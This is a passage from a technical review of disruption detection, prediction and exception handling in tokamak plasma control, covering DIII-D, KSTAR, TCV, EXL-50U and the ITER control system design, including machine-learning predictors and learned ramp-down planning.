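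A single shot cannot give a success rate, but this one tested a conflict between two responses, which a separate controller for each event would handle badly. Switching off the microwaves protected the machine but also stopped them from suppressing the island, so ONFR had to protect the machine first and then find another way to deal with the island. In later DIII-D experiments, ONFR also decided whether to use the microwaves for profile control or tearing-mode suppression.

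Vu and colleagues criticise earlier event-handling designs, including one built on finite-state machines, for linking events directly to actuators. Such a supervisor must contain details of the machine's hardware, which makes it harder to move to another tokamak. TCV's danger and reaction levels avoid this problem. However, a direct link lets an engineer trace an event to its response in one step.

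When recovery fails, the type of shutdown also matters. Barr, Sammuli and colleagues compared two types of fast emergency shutdown after locked modes on DIII-D. In one, the plasma was limited by a solid surface inside the vessel, and in the other it kept its X-point. More than half of the shutdowns with a limited plasma reached a normalised current (I_p/aB) below 0.3, which corresponds to ITER's requirement of 3 MA, before they ended. Most of those that kept the X-point disrupted above 0.8. During the 2019–20 campaign, early shutdowns after large rotating or locked modes helped avoid an estimated 32 disruptions in other groups' experiments. The number is an estimate because nobody can know which of those plasmas would have recovered.

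Barr (2020) sets a target for each layer. Continuous control should prevent more than 99% of disruptions, temporary changes to the plasma should handle less than 0.9%, emergency shutdown less than 0.09%, and mitigation less than 0.01%. Emergency shutdown would therefore need to succeed about nine times out of ten when the earlier layers fail. Its success rate after locked modes is only somewhat above one half, which makes early detection more important.

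### What KSTAR uses

KSTAR's control system is adapted from DIII-D's, so it was a natural place to port ONFR. Engineers did port it, but in 2019 KSTAR had probably used ONFR only in experiments and relied on another scheme for daily protection. Eidietis, Humphreys and colleagues describe early tests of locked-mode handling on both machines, and Eidietis (2018), in *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System*, lists ONFR as operating on DIII-D, KSTAR and the Chinese tokamak EAST in October 2018. Seven months later, Hahn, Bak and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Challenges in KSTAR plasma control toward long-pulse, high-performance experiments*, still called the ONFR design "upcoming" and described the other scheme, which would be compatible with it.

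That scheme sorts faults by what they do to the plasma current:

| Can the control system still manage the current? | Severity | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, and the shot can go on | Low | Continue |
| Only well enough to ramp it down | Medium | Soft stop |
| No | High | Hard stop |

For the soft stop, KSTAR uses a ramp-down called a forced landing, which keeps the current and position under control. *Implementation of the forced landing scheme under off-normal events in KSTAR* (Johnson, Oh and colleagues, 2018) describes it as routine. According to Strait and colleagues, it uses simplified shape and position control for robustness.

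Hahn and colleagues describe one stop leading to another. A fault in the armour for a neutral beam triggered a forced landing. Engineers had added a rule that turns the beams off below 200 kA, because the plasma is then too thin to absorb them and they would pass through and hit the far wall. The loss of beam power then caused a fault for too little plasma current, for which the set response was a hard stop. A hard stop is fairly harmless at such a low current, but the same sequence at full current would not be, and reviewers who looked at each rule separately could easily miss it.

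KSTAR has since connected more of its detectors to responses. *Tokamak Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting Research and First Real-time Application* (Sabbagh, Park and Riquezes, 2022) reports that a message from the real-time version of DECAF triggered a plasma shutdown. Real-time DECAF had eight types of event by 2025, up from two in 2022, according to *First Demonstration of Disruption Avoidance by Real-Time Physics-Based Disruption Event Characterization* (Sabbagh, Bustos-Ramirez and colleagues, 2025).

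KSTAR's detector now triggers massive gas injection if it finds that a VDE has begun, while its forecaster lowers the elongation if it finds that the plasma is getting too close to vertical instability. In the first shot saved by lowering the elongation, elongation fell to 1.6 and beta_N to 2. After some tuning, the team could keep elongation at 2.0 and beta_N at 2.7, so the settings caused much of the performance loss in the first attempt. A forecast of mode locking can also switch on a rotating magnetic field, but in the published shot the warning never reached the level needed to do so.

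### Why vertical control dominates on EXL-50U

The detector that deserves the most care varies by machine. EXL-50U, run by the company ENN in China, is a spherical tokamak, a design with a small central hole and naturally tall plasmas. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted 95 disruptions in 251 consecutive shots, a rate of 38%. They attribute 77% of these to vertical displacement events (VDEs), 13% to radiation, 5% to locked modes and 5% to other causes.

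About 73 disruptions therefore came from VDEs and about five from locked modes. If none of the plasmas saved had then disrupted for another reason, a perfect response to locked modes would have lowered the disruption rate from 38% to about 36%, and preventing every VDE would have lowered it to about 9%. On DIII-D, by contrast, islands that slowed or locked accounted for more than 18% of disruptions.

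Xing and colleagues compare their 77% figure for EXL-50U with JET, where about 41% of 4,854 disruptions developed the uneven currents associated with VDEs. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because the EXL-50U figure counts causes, while the uneven currents counted at JET can appear after something else has started the disruption. The 77% also comes from one period of operation, with its own mix of experiments.

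The shots in this count came well before those in which Xing and colleagues tested a learned vertical controller, so the figures describe classical control. With that control, plasmas limited by a solid surface usually stayed within millimetres of their target, but those with an X-point often kept oscillating by about 5 cm. These oscillations make VDEs harder to detect, because a displacement threshold has to be larger than the normal oscillation. By the time a VDE crosses that threshold, much of the time to react has gone. A velocity threshold has the same problem, since an oscillating plasma also moves quickly. Better vertical control would therefore reduce the number of VDEs and allow a lower threshold for detecting the rest.

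### Detectors without equilibrium reconstruction

Some learned controllers work without equilibrium reconstruction, as the one that Subbotin and colleagues ran on DIII-D does. If nothing else in the control system computes the equilibrium, some detectors carry on and others lose their input:

| Detector | Without reconstruction |
| --- | --- |
| Vertical displacement from fast magnetic sensors | Works |
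| Rotating tearing mode | Works |
| Locked-mode amplitude | Works |
| Plasma current deviation | Works |
| Equipment faults | Works |
| Distance from the locked island to the plasma edge | Loses its input |
| Distance from the plasma to the wall | Loses its input |
| Edge safety factor or elongation near a limit | Loses its input |
| KSTAR's VDE forecast, which needs the current distribution in two dimensions | Loses its input |

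The fast, simple detectors remain, but most of what is lost would have given early warning. A protective layer could still end the shot or fire the mitigation system, but it would have fewer chances to avoid having to do so.

Learned control can also hamper some responses. A pickup coil can detect a 2/1 island without equilibrium reconstruction, but aiming microwaves at the island requires locating the surface where the safety factor is 2. When a policy commands the coils, the control system can lower the elongation after a VDE forecast only if the policy accepts new shape targets.

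Even the detectors that still work may need new thresholds. The test on current compares the measured value with the requested one, and a policy without integral action can settle slightly off target. A 2 kA threshold that suited a PID controller could therefore trigger an alarm during stable operation, since the errors in some of the TCV shots exceeded 2 kA.

The simplest solution is to keep the reconstruction running beside the network and send its output only to the monitors, which restores their missing inputs and keeps reconstruction out of the control loop. The monitors would still not be independent of the policy, because both use the same magnetic sensors. They may also handle lost sensors less well than a policy trained to do so, such as the one by Sorokin and colleagues. A vertical-position estimate built from a fixed sum of probe signals would be wrong if some of those probes failed,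 so the detector could raise a false alarm or miss a real event while the policy was still controlling the plasma.

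## Disruption predictors as triggers for ramp-down and mitigation

Each of the detectors described so far responds to one kind of event. A disruption predictor combines many signals into a single number, disruptivity, that estimates how likely the plasma is to disrupt soon. Software raises an alarm when this number crosses a threshold. Many published tests measure only how many disruptions the alarm would have caught. To use the alarm as a trigger, engineers also have to choose the action, make sure there is enough time to carry it out, and know the consequences of a false alarm.

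### Matching the alarm to an action

The control system can steer the plasma away from the danger, ramp it down, or fire the mitigation system:

| Action | Warning needed | What the predictor has to supply | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer away by changing heating, shape or gas | Often hundreds of milliseconds | The kind of problem and how close it is | Some performance |
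| Ramp down | At least the length of the ramp-down, 200 ms in one DIII-D test | A yes or no, ideally with a cause | The rest of the shot |
| Fire mitigation | About 30 ms on ITER, 15 ms on EXL-50U | A yes or no | The rest of the shot and a delay before the next |

According to *Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting in Tokamaks* (Sabbagh, 2018), a predictor should forecast a specific event, continuously measure how close the plasma is to it, leave enough lead time, run in real time, and extend to a new machine before that machine operates. High accuracy on recorded shots does not guarantee that a predictor meets any of these requirements.

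Researchers usually report a detection rate, the share of disruptive shots with an alarm in time, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other shots with any alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The rates also depend on whether one counts short stretches of data or whole shots. Fu and colleagues trained a disruption predictor for DIII-D alongside their tearing-mode predictor. It could detect more than 80% of dangerous 100-millisecond stretches with under 10% false alarms. On whole shots, with an alarm after five consecutive stretches above a threshold of 0.25, it had a detection rate of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

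The required warning time can matter even more. On Alcator C-Mod, a compact tokamak at MIT, a group of neural networks caught about 94% of disruptions when one millisecond of warning was enough, but only about 55% when 20 milliseconds were required (Granetz, Rea and colleagues, 2019, *Progress on applying machine learning to disruption prediction*). A detection rate without a warning time is therefore of little use for judging whether a predictor could trigger a ramp-down or mitigation.

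### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 10% of shots would disrupt, and that a predictor detects 95% of those and raises false alarms in 5% of the others. In 1,000 shots there are 100 disruptive ones, which produce 95 correct alarms, and 900 harmless ones, which produce 45 false alarms. The predictor is right in 95 of 140 alarms, or about 68%. In general, with a share p of disruptive shots, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct alarms is

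P = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of a neural predictor on 160 shots. The predictor caught 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 18 of the other 109 shots, so in this formula d is 82.4% and f is 16.5%.

| Share of shots that would disrupt | Correct alarms at d = 95%, f = 5% | Correct alarms at the EXL-50U rates |
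| --- | --- | --- |
| 32%, as in the EXL-50U test | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 68% | 36% |
| 1%, ITER's eventual limit | 16% | 5% |

The same predictor therefore becomes less reliable as the machine gets better at avoiding disruptions by other means. Whether this matters depends on the loss B that acting on a correct alarm prevents and the loss F that acting on a false one causes. Acting is worthwhile on average when P·B > (1 − P)·F, where P is the probability that an alarm is correct. At P = 68%, F can be up to about twice B, but at 16% it has to be less than about a fifth of B. Even at 16%, firing the mitigation system would be the right choice on ITER, where B could be a long repair and F a lost shot, but probably not on a small machine that disrupts without damage.

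### Random forests on DIII-D

DIII-D's control system has run a random-forest predictor, DPRF, on more than 900 shots. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies measurements using yes-or-no tests, such as whether q95 is below a certain value. Training picks the tests that best separate samples taken close to a disruption from the rest. A single large tree tends to overfit its training data, so DPRF averages the outputs of 500 trees grown independently.

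Granetz and colleagues describe its nine inputs, which include the locked-mode signal, q95, the density relative to its empirical limit, the error in plasma current, and the width of the temperature profile. The training data came from about 5,300 shots, 16% of them disruptive, and covered only the flat top. The team excluded deliberate disruptions and those caused by hardware faults, and labeled a sample as close to a disruption if it fell within the last 350 milliseconds before one. Each evaluation takes 250 to 300 microseconds.

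In flat-top disruptions, disruptivity typically rose above 60% about 240 milliseconds before the event. The false-alarm rate was about 7%. Some of these alarms were reasonable, because the plasma had suffered a minor disruption or a temperature collapse and then recovered. Excluding these, the rate was about 5%. Other false alarms came from harmless locked modes or a faulty signal.

*A real-time machine learning-based disruption predictor in DIII-D* (2019) reports less favourable results. It simulated alarms shot by shot and found that DPRF could detect almost all disruptive shots, on average a few hundred milliseconds ahead, but only with many false alarms. A relatively high fraction of the false alarms came in the first 500 milliseconds of the flat top. The paper concludes that DPRF does not meet ITER's requirements, which include a success rate above 95%. This does not necessarily contradict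 the 7% figure, because the rates depend on which performance measure is optimised.

DPRF can also show which inputs raised the disruptivity by adding up each input's effects along a sample's path through each tree. A supervisor could use this to choose between reducing the gas and aiming microwaves at a magnetic island. The action published so far is simpler. *A Machine Learning-based Real Time Disruption Predictor on DIII-D* reports one ITER-like shot in which operators used the real-time warning to ramp down the current and avoid a disruption.

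### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network passes an internal state from one time step to the next, so it can pick up slow trends that a random forest misses when it classifies each time step separately. Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019), in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, built a recurrent network called FRNN, with convolutional layers that condense whole temperature and density profiles into a few numbers. They trained and tested it on several thousand shots from DIII-D and JET, and counted a detection only if the alarm came at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption.

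In one disruptive shot, FRNN responded to a rise in core radiation that lasted about a second, which gradient-boosted decision trees, the best of the simpler methods, missed. The trees did slightly better than FRNN when training and test shots were drawn at random from the same DIII-D campaigns, but FRNN did better when the test shots differed from the training shots.

Kates-Harbeck and colleagues say that only closed-loop use during live operation can definitively show a predictor's merit. Tang later reported that FRNN had run in DIII-D's control system on more than 200 shots in May and June 2020, taking about 1.7 milliseconds per prediction. Its output did not yet drive any actuators.

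### DECAF on KSTAR

DECAF uses physics models to forecast specific events. Its locking forecaster, for example, compares the forces that keep a magnetic island rotating with those that slow it down, and computes the frequency below which the island will lock. *High-Accuracy Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting for database analysis and real-time application* reports that the forecaster was right in every one of more than 50 KSTAR shots, about half of which disrupted. Its warnings came 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the expected disruption and triggered controlled shutdowns, gas injection and other responses.

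These were dedicated experiments on one type of disruption. If 25 of the shots were disruptive and the forecaster caught all 25, its true detection rate in such plasmas could still be as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. *Tokamak Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting Research* (Sabbagh, 2021) reports a detection rate above 91%, against a goal of at least 98%, and a false-alarm rate of about 8% over about 10,000 recorded shots with all kinds of disruption. The larger sample is the better guide to routine operation, although DECAF has improved since then.

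The long warnings are the more useful result. *First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting and Associated Research* (Sabbagh, 2023) describes a shot in which the forecast came 0.47 seconds before the island locked and 1.28 seconds before the current quench. In another shot, DECAF triggered gas injection about 0.68 seconds before the point when a comparison shot had disrupted. Injection needs far less time than this, and a gentler response at that stage might have saved the plasma.

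In the 2025 experiments, Sabbagh and colleagues linked different warning levels to different actions. At level 2, the vertical-stability forecaster adjusts the elongation in proportion to the gap between a computed stability measure and a target of 1.3. Level 3 is a critical warning, intended to leave at least the roughly 50 milliseconds that the team allows for mitigation on ITER.

On recorded data from thousands of plasmas, the VDE detector that triggers gas injection correctly predicted 100% of cases on KSTAR and MAST-U and 98.6% on NSTX. Another DECAF module detects collapses in electron temperature about 0.7 seconds before a disruption, but it has been tested only on databases and not yet used for control. Sabbagh and colleagues show that the VDE detector can trigger gas injection in closed loop, including in two different plasma configurations, but they do not give a success rate for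 these 2025 shots.

### A gas trigger on EXL-50U

The EXL-50U predictor is a small convolutional network that reads the last 20 milliseconds of eight signals every millisecond. The signals cover radiation, density, plasma position, the plasma current and its reference, and the current in the toroidal field coils. Zhou and colleagues trained and validated it on 802 earlier shots. In normal operation, the chain from measurement to command takes less than a millisecond, and the gas valve opens fully within another half millisecond.

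The team tested the effect of the gas in shot 14814, which was not part of the series of 160. The core temperature fell from about 800 to 150 electronvolts between two measurements 20 milliseconds apart. The second measurement came 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and the plasma current began its rapid fall about 8 milliseconds later. The required warning of 15 milliseconds therefore leaves little margin.

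The two tests don't yet give a measured success rate for automatic mitigation. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for disruptions mitigated by predictor-triggered injection. The valve was presumably disconnected when they counted false alarms in the 160 shots, because if every alarm had triggered the gas, nobody could have known which alarms were false.

Some disruption predictors have been connected directly to an actuator. On J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, a neural network closes the gas valve when it predicts a density-limit disruption, with an average warning time of about 40 milliseconds. On KSTAR, a 2025 experiment connected a random forest predictor to mitigation in plasmas with a current of around 1 MA.

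| Predictor | Extent of the test | Action on the plasma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPRF, DIII-D | More than 900 live shots | One reported ramp-down |
| Fu and colleagues, DIII-D | One series of live shots | Seven fast ramp-downs |
| FRNN, DIII-D | More than 200 live shots | None |
| DECAF locking forecaster, KSTAR | More than 50 live shots | Several shutdowns and gas injections |
| DECAF vertical forecaster, KSTAR | Live shots in the 2025 experiments | Lower elongation |
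| DECAF temperature-collapse module | Recorded data | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, EXL-50U | 160 live shots | Gas tested separately, no success rate |

### Ramp-downs that disrupt

A ramp-down removes the energy that would cause damage, but it also takes the plasma through conditions that can make it disrupt. One reason is the density limit. Physicists measure how close a plasma is to it by the Greenwald fraction,

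f = n·πa² / I_p,

where n is the average density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the minor radius in metres and I_p is the current in megaamperes. If the current falls from 140 to 40 kA and nothing else changes, f rises by a factor of 3.5. To keep f constant, n·a² has to fall to 29% of its starting value, and particles take time to leave the plasma. Shrinking the plasma helps, but can make its vertical position less stable.

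Fu and colleagues report that 41% of DIII-D's disruptions since 2012 came during the ramp-down. The share was smaller in Sweeney and colleagues' sample, which contained only fast disruptions. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a high-performance campaign on JET in which most disruptions came during termination. Raising the plasma current in that campaign from 3 to 3.5 MA increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

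Fu and colleagues used their predictor during the ramp-down. It used decision trees, trained on 1,906 disruptive and 2,000 non-disruptive shots, to estimate the likelihood of a disruption within the next 250 milliseconds. When this likelihood passed a threshold, DIII-D's off-normal and fault response system switched to a faster ramp-down that ended the plasma within 200 milliseconds, whatever its current.

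The disruptivity threshold was chosen to leave time for the 200-millisecond fast ramp-down. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.4 shortens the median warning from 320 to 250 milliseconds, which is still enough, and gives fewer false alarms. But half the cases have less warning than the median. In shot 174720, run earlier without the controller, disruptivity crossed even the lower threshold only 70 milliseconds before the disruption, enough time for about a third of the ramp-down.

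In the test series, the predictor triggered the fast ramp-down in seven shots. All seven either avoided a disruption or disrupted at a plasma current below 0.3 MA, roughly DIII-D's equivalent of the 3 MA that ITER can tolerate. In shot 176339, for instance, the alarm came at 5.80 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 6.01 seconds with only about 50 kA remaining. The predictor missed one disruption above the limit, at 0.36 MA in shot 176319.

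These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many of the seven plasmas would have disrupted at high current without intervention. The same missing calibration that affected the tearing-mode tests also made the predictor's magnetic input wrong in these shots. Running half the shots with the trigger disconnected would have given a direct comparison.

### Planning a ramp-down with a learned model

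A safer ramp-down would help whether or not an alarm starts it. Wang, Pau and colleagues used a learned simulator and reinforcement learning to make ramp-downs safer on TCV. Their high-performance plasmas, with beta_N above 2 and a density near the limit, had tended to disrupt during the existing ramp-down.

Their simulator combines physics equations with neural networks. For the stored energy W, it solves

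dW/dt = −W/τ + P_ohmic − P_radiated + P_external,

where τ is the time over which the plasma loses its energy and the P terms are resistive heating, radiation, and heating from beams and microwaves. A similar equation describes the density. The team wrote τ as a product of powers of quantities such as current and density, as physicists usually do, and fitted the exponents to TCV data. A neural network can correct the result by at most 25% either way. Other networks estimate the resistive heating, the radiation and the growth rate of the vertical instability.

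The model needed only 311 shots for training because its equations already contain much of the physics. Another 131 shots were used for validation. Only five shots in the data came near the high-performance conditions. The team then refitted the confinement laws on 44 low-current shots. On the validation shots, the model predicted most of the main quantities to within tens of percent, even in the worst 5% of cases. It could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one GPU.

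The policy trained in this simulator receives only the time as input, so it produces a fixed plan for current, beam power, elongation and minor radius, which has to work across all the simulated conditions. The simulations varied the starting state, the accuracy of the controls and the behaviour of the plasma. Half of them started in H-mode and half in L-mode, because a plasma can lose H-mode before the ramp-down starts. The reward favoured reaching 40 kA and 0.5 kJ quickly. It penalised crossing limits on the Greenwald fraction, q95, poloidal beta (a measure of plasma pressure) and vertical growth rate, but only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed them. Without that allowance, the worst cases would have made the plan very slow.

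Operators programmed the plan into TCV's control system, with the beam power going through the SAMONE supervisor. The experiment went as follows:

| Shot | Starting current | Change | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81101, 81102 | 140 kA | Original ramp-down | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | 140 kA | First optimised plan | Reached the target current and energy, then disrupted |
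| 81741, 81745 | 140 kA | Search for a radial-control fault | Used for debugging |
| 81751 | 140 kA | Fault fixed | Vertical displacement and disruption |
| 81830 | 140 kA | Position errors added to training | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82875, 82876 | 140 kA | Model and plan retrained | Ended below 40 kA |
| 82877, 82878 | 170 kA | Plan for an untried current | Ended below 40 kA |

The radial-control fault was unrelated to the learned model. According to the supplement to the preprint of the same title (2025), it came from an old term in the control software that grew as 1/I_p², so its effect increased as the current fell. The supplement also describes a software fault that made the current spike at the end of shot 81830. The team took the lowest current before the spike as the end of that shot, reasoning that machines where disruptions matter would have protection against such faults.

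Shot 81751 failed because a small error in the plasma's distance from the inner wall raised the vertical growth rate about tenfold, although the planned plasma was stable enough. After the team added such errors to the training, the new plan kept the plasma larger and so closer to the outer wall, which slows vertical motion. Shot 82875 had similar position errors without the jump in growth rate, although its plasma was more elongated. A planner that assumes perfect control can therefore pick a plan that small position errors make unsafe.

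The team recorded its predictions before the last four shots, without publishing them, so they could not be adjusted to fit the results. The 170 kA test was the hardest because the TCV data contained no ramp-downs from this scenario. In shot 82878, stored energy and density followed the predictions well, and most measurements fell within the predicted range. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, and the plasma also left H-mode earlier than expected. In shot 82877, a neutral beam lost power and a tearing mode appeared. The model included neither event, and the plasma moved further from the predictions, but the shot still ended without a disruption.

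Stored energy at termination was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance shots (p < 0.05), but current was significantly lower only when the debugging shots were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small. The last five shots all succeeded, but even if they had been identical repeats, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The strongest evidence is probably the 170 kA test, where the predictions preceded the experiment and both attempts succeeded.

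The plans were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same simulator might find similar ones. The fast simulator may therefore matter more than the reinforcement learning. It also let the team retrain both the model and the plan in under 10 hours, between experimental days.

These ramp-downs were planned as part of the shot, but an emergency ramp-down can start at any moment, including when a magnetic island is already growing or a neutral beam has been lost. Wang and colleagues suggest adding tearing modes and impurities to the model, and either adjusting the plan in real time or preparing a library of plans. With such a library, a predictor that identifies the cause of its alarm could help a supervisor choose a plan from it.

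### New machines, new regimes and new controllers

A common objection to trained predictors is that they learn patterns specific to one machine, and data from DIII-D support it. Granetz and colleagues include a manual study of more than 250 disruptions there, 132 of which began with a locked mode. Of these 132, 79% came from experiments on locked modes, tearing modes or the use of magnetic perturbations to control the plasma edge. Of the 21 that began with a cold, radiating region at the plasma edge, 19 came from experiments on cooling the exhaust. A predictor trained on such data therefore learns patterns that partly reflect which experiments physicists were running in those years.

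When Zhou and colleagues mixed EXL-50U shots from all periods and tested a disruption predictor on a random fifth of them, the false-alarm rate was 7.2%. On later shots, in live operation, it was 16.5%, while the detection rate barely changed, from 84.1% to 82.4%. The random test set made the predictor look better than it was because similar shots from the same period ended up in both training and testing.

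Evidence also suggests that predictors can transfer between tokamaks. FRNN, trained on DIII-D alone, made useful predictions on the larger JET, and adding a few JET shots to its training data brought its performance close to that of a network trained on the full JET data with the same signals. Strait and colleagues report that earlier attempts at transfer had mixed success, but cite a test in which just two shots from the new machine, one disruptive and one not, improved accuracy significantly. They also cite predictors trained from scratch that performed satisfactorily after a few tens of disruptions.

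*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) applies a predictor from another tokamak to EAST from the first shot and updates it as data arrive. The remaining late alarms came in shots whose warning signs appeared less than 20 milliseconds before the disruption, which is the time allowed for gas injection. More training would not fix these late alarms, but a faster injector might be able to act within the shorter warning time.

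The objection to transferring a trained predictor holds if the predictor is moved unchanged, but is weaker if it gets some data from the new machine. ITER could collect such data at low current, where disruptions do less harm. The jump in disruptions on JET between 3 and 3.5 MA is a reason to increase the current in small steps and check the predictor at each step. Physics-based forecasts such as DECAF's should extrapolate better because they compute a stability limit from present plasma conditions, but their thresholds still need checking on each machine.

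A learned controller can create the same problem on a familiar machine. Rothstein (2024), who works on such controllers at DIII-D, thinks machine learning is good at keeping a plasma stable in regimes that experiments have explored but poor at extrapolating to new ones. A policy can find a combination of shape, heating and current profile that operators never used, where the predictor's error rates are unknown. A policy that holds the plasma current slightly off target could also skew DPRF's output, because DPRF takes the error in plasma current as an input.

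The risk is greater if the policy was trained against the predictor. The tearing-mode policy on DIII-D learned to keep tearability low, as estimated by one network. This training rewards any state that the network scores as safe, including states it scores wrongly. A supervisor using the same network would miss these cases, so the supervisor needs a predictor with different training and preferably different inputs. It could also check whether the current measurements resemble the predictor's training data, and switch to simpler detectors if they don't.

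Once a predictor triggers ramp-down or mitigation, its errors become harder to measure. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had this problem on JET, where the mitigation system ended many shots long before any disruption, so nobody could tell which would have disrupted. A predictor retrained on those shots would have no reliable labels for the cases that matter most. At low current, operators could leave the trigger disconnected in a random share of shots to keep measuring how often its alarms are right. At full current on ITER, an unmitigated disruption would be too damaging to risk for that information.

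## Exception handling and event forecasting in the ITER design

ITER's designers want the PCS to solve most problems, mainly through ordinary feedback, long before mitigation is needed. *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* (Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2020) reports that experience and better control cut the disruption rate in DIII-D's steady-state experiments from 10–15% of shots to below 1–2% between 1997 and 2009. Exception handling is for problems that feedback cannot manage. Strait and colleagues say that the machine and its planned scenarios should be reliable enough to make exceptions extremely rare.

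### What counts as an exception

ITER's glossary defines an event as an unusual occurrence that might matter for control, and an exception as an event that requires a change in the method of control.

If the plasma drifts outward by a centimetre, the position controller changes the coil voltages, using the same sensors, gains and targets as before. This is ordinary feedback, however large the correction. If some sensors fail and the controller switches to others, the control method has changed, so the failure is an exception. Other exceptions lead to changes in the gains, the target waveforms, the actuators or the whole control scheme. Feedback continues during an exception and still has to meet its normal requirements.

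The boundary between continuous control and exception handling also depends on which events designers expect. In their 2015 paper, Humphreys and colleagues treat a tearing mode in a high-pressure plasma as unplanned but expected, so continuous control can temporarily redirect microwaves to suppress it. If a mirror cannot turn towards the magnetic island in time, the control system probably abandons the attempt and raises an exception, which may end the shot. This could easily happen on ITER, where two sets of microwave launchers share power supplies that take 2 to 3 seconds to switch between them.

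The PCS handles exceptions in four steps. If a density signal fails while a tearing mode is growing, detection flags both events. Filtering then checks whether each one matters in the current context, for example whether any active controller uses the density signal. Arbitration ranks the remaining exceptions, and handling selects the actions. Engineers can write the decision logic as finite-state machines, if-then rules or behaviour trees, which try a list of options in order. ASDEX Upgrade uses a behaviour tree to choose its density measurement based on signal quality and plasma state.

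### Three classes of response

Raupp, Pautasso and colleagues (2017), in *Preliminary exception handling analysis for the ITER plasma control system*, sort the responses into three classes by how much of the control system they change. The examples here are illustrations:

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The behaviour of one control function | The density controller switches to a backup measurement |
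| The structure of connected controllers | A neutral beam fails, so profile control takes over the other beam and pressure control switches to radio waves |
| The goal of control, and with it the course of the pulse | A controlled shutdown replaces the rest of the flat top |

TCV's reaction levels instead rank responses by how serious the situation is, so the two scales can differ. For example, losing a vertical-position sensor at full current is dangerous, but if a good backup exists, the response changes only one function.

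As on TCV, the number of cases can become unmanageable. Humphreys and colleagues warn against listing every possible state and transition, and ITER's designers prefer a few general responses. In an invented example, if 20 different exceptions can occur and designers plan for three of them in any order, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences. If every sequence leads to one of five general responses, and engineers test each response from ten starting conditions, they need only 50 tests.

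Each general response then has to work in many situations. ITER's rapid shutdown, for example, will need coil currents, heating and gas flow to be calculated in real time from the plasma's state when the shutdown begins. Raupp and Rapson (2016), in a poster of the same title, describe a database of cases used to find responses that could serve several exceptions. Separate research groups collected the cases for each phase of the pulse, and for disruptions and runaway electrons.

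### Local and central handling on ASDEX Upgrade

Several ideas in the design of ITER's control system came from ASDEX Upgrade's, including the separation of local from central exception handling. Treutterer, Cole and colleagues give examples of both in *ASDEX Upgrade Discharge Control System*.

In local handling, a component deals with its own fault. Reconstruction software checks each magnetic probe against confidence limits and replaces an outlier with a weighted sum of the other readings. If a neutral beam trips, the actuator manager can substitute another. A feedback controller that loses an input falls back to a more robust mode with different inputs and, as a last resort, to preset commands.

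Central handling coordinates several components. The pulse schedule consists of segments, each with its own target waveforms and rules for choosing the next segment. In shot 24137, the loop voltage crossed a threshold that indicated a locked mode. The supervisor interrupted the schedule with a repair segment, which switched on microwave heating and raised the density target, and then resumed the original schedule.

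The supervisor can also select a soft landing, which calculates new waveforms from the present state of the plasma and coils. The plasma first becomes rounder and more stable while its current falls moderately and the heating shuts down in stages. The plasma current then falls quickly to zero. In one example, this took 1.6 seconds, and the remaining coil currents took another 1.5 seconds to ramp down.

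In *Event detection and exception handling strategies in the ASDEX Upgrade discharge control system* (2013), Treutterer, Neu and colleagues explain that local handling confines the effect of an event to a minimal part of the system. When the reconstruction software replaces a bad probe reading, the position controller still receives a good position, and the supervisor does not have to act. Without the repair, that one bad probe could lead the controller to push the plasma towards the wall, where overheating could trip a beam and lower the plasma pressure. Local handling also keeps the supervisor's rules simple, because they do not have to cover every sensor.

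However, successful repairs can hide a gradual decline. An actuator manager that has replaced several beams may have no spare left for the next fault. In ITER's design, a component escalates a problem to the supervisor when it cannot solve it or has tried and failed. Reporting successful repairs as well would be sensible, so that the supervisor can track how much reserve remains.

A learned controller that reads raw magnetic signals would bypass repairs made in the reconstruction software. Engineers would have to repair the signals before the network received them, or train the network to cope with missing ones. Fixed commands would not work as a fallback for a policy that stabilises an elongated plasma.

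### Three ways to look ahead

How far ahead ITER has to forecast depends on the response. Humphreys and colleagues estimated in 2015 that gas injection needs about 10 milliseconds of warning, although Strait and colleagues later gave about 30 milliseconds for mitigation. If the control system first has to reshape or move the plasma, it needs several hundred milliseconds. Changes in the current profile or the growth of a magnetic island may require forecasting up to a few seconds ahead.

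One way to forecast events is to simulate the plasma faster than real time. The simulation starts from the latest estimate of the plasma's state, calculates the next few seconds, and restarts when new measurements arrive. The leading candidate is RAPTOR, a code that solves equations for how heat and current spread from the plasma's centre to its edge. *Real-time capable first principle based modelling of tokamak turbulent transport* (2015) reports that RAPTOR simulated a 300-second ITER shot in 10 seconds on one processor, compared with 24 hours for an established set of codes. Much of the speedup came from a neural network that approximates a turbulence model and runs about 100,000 times faster than the model itself.

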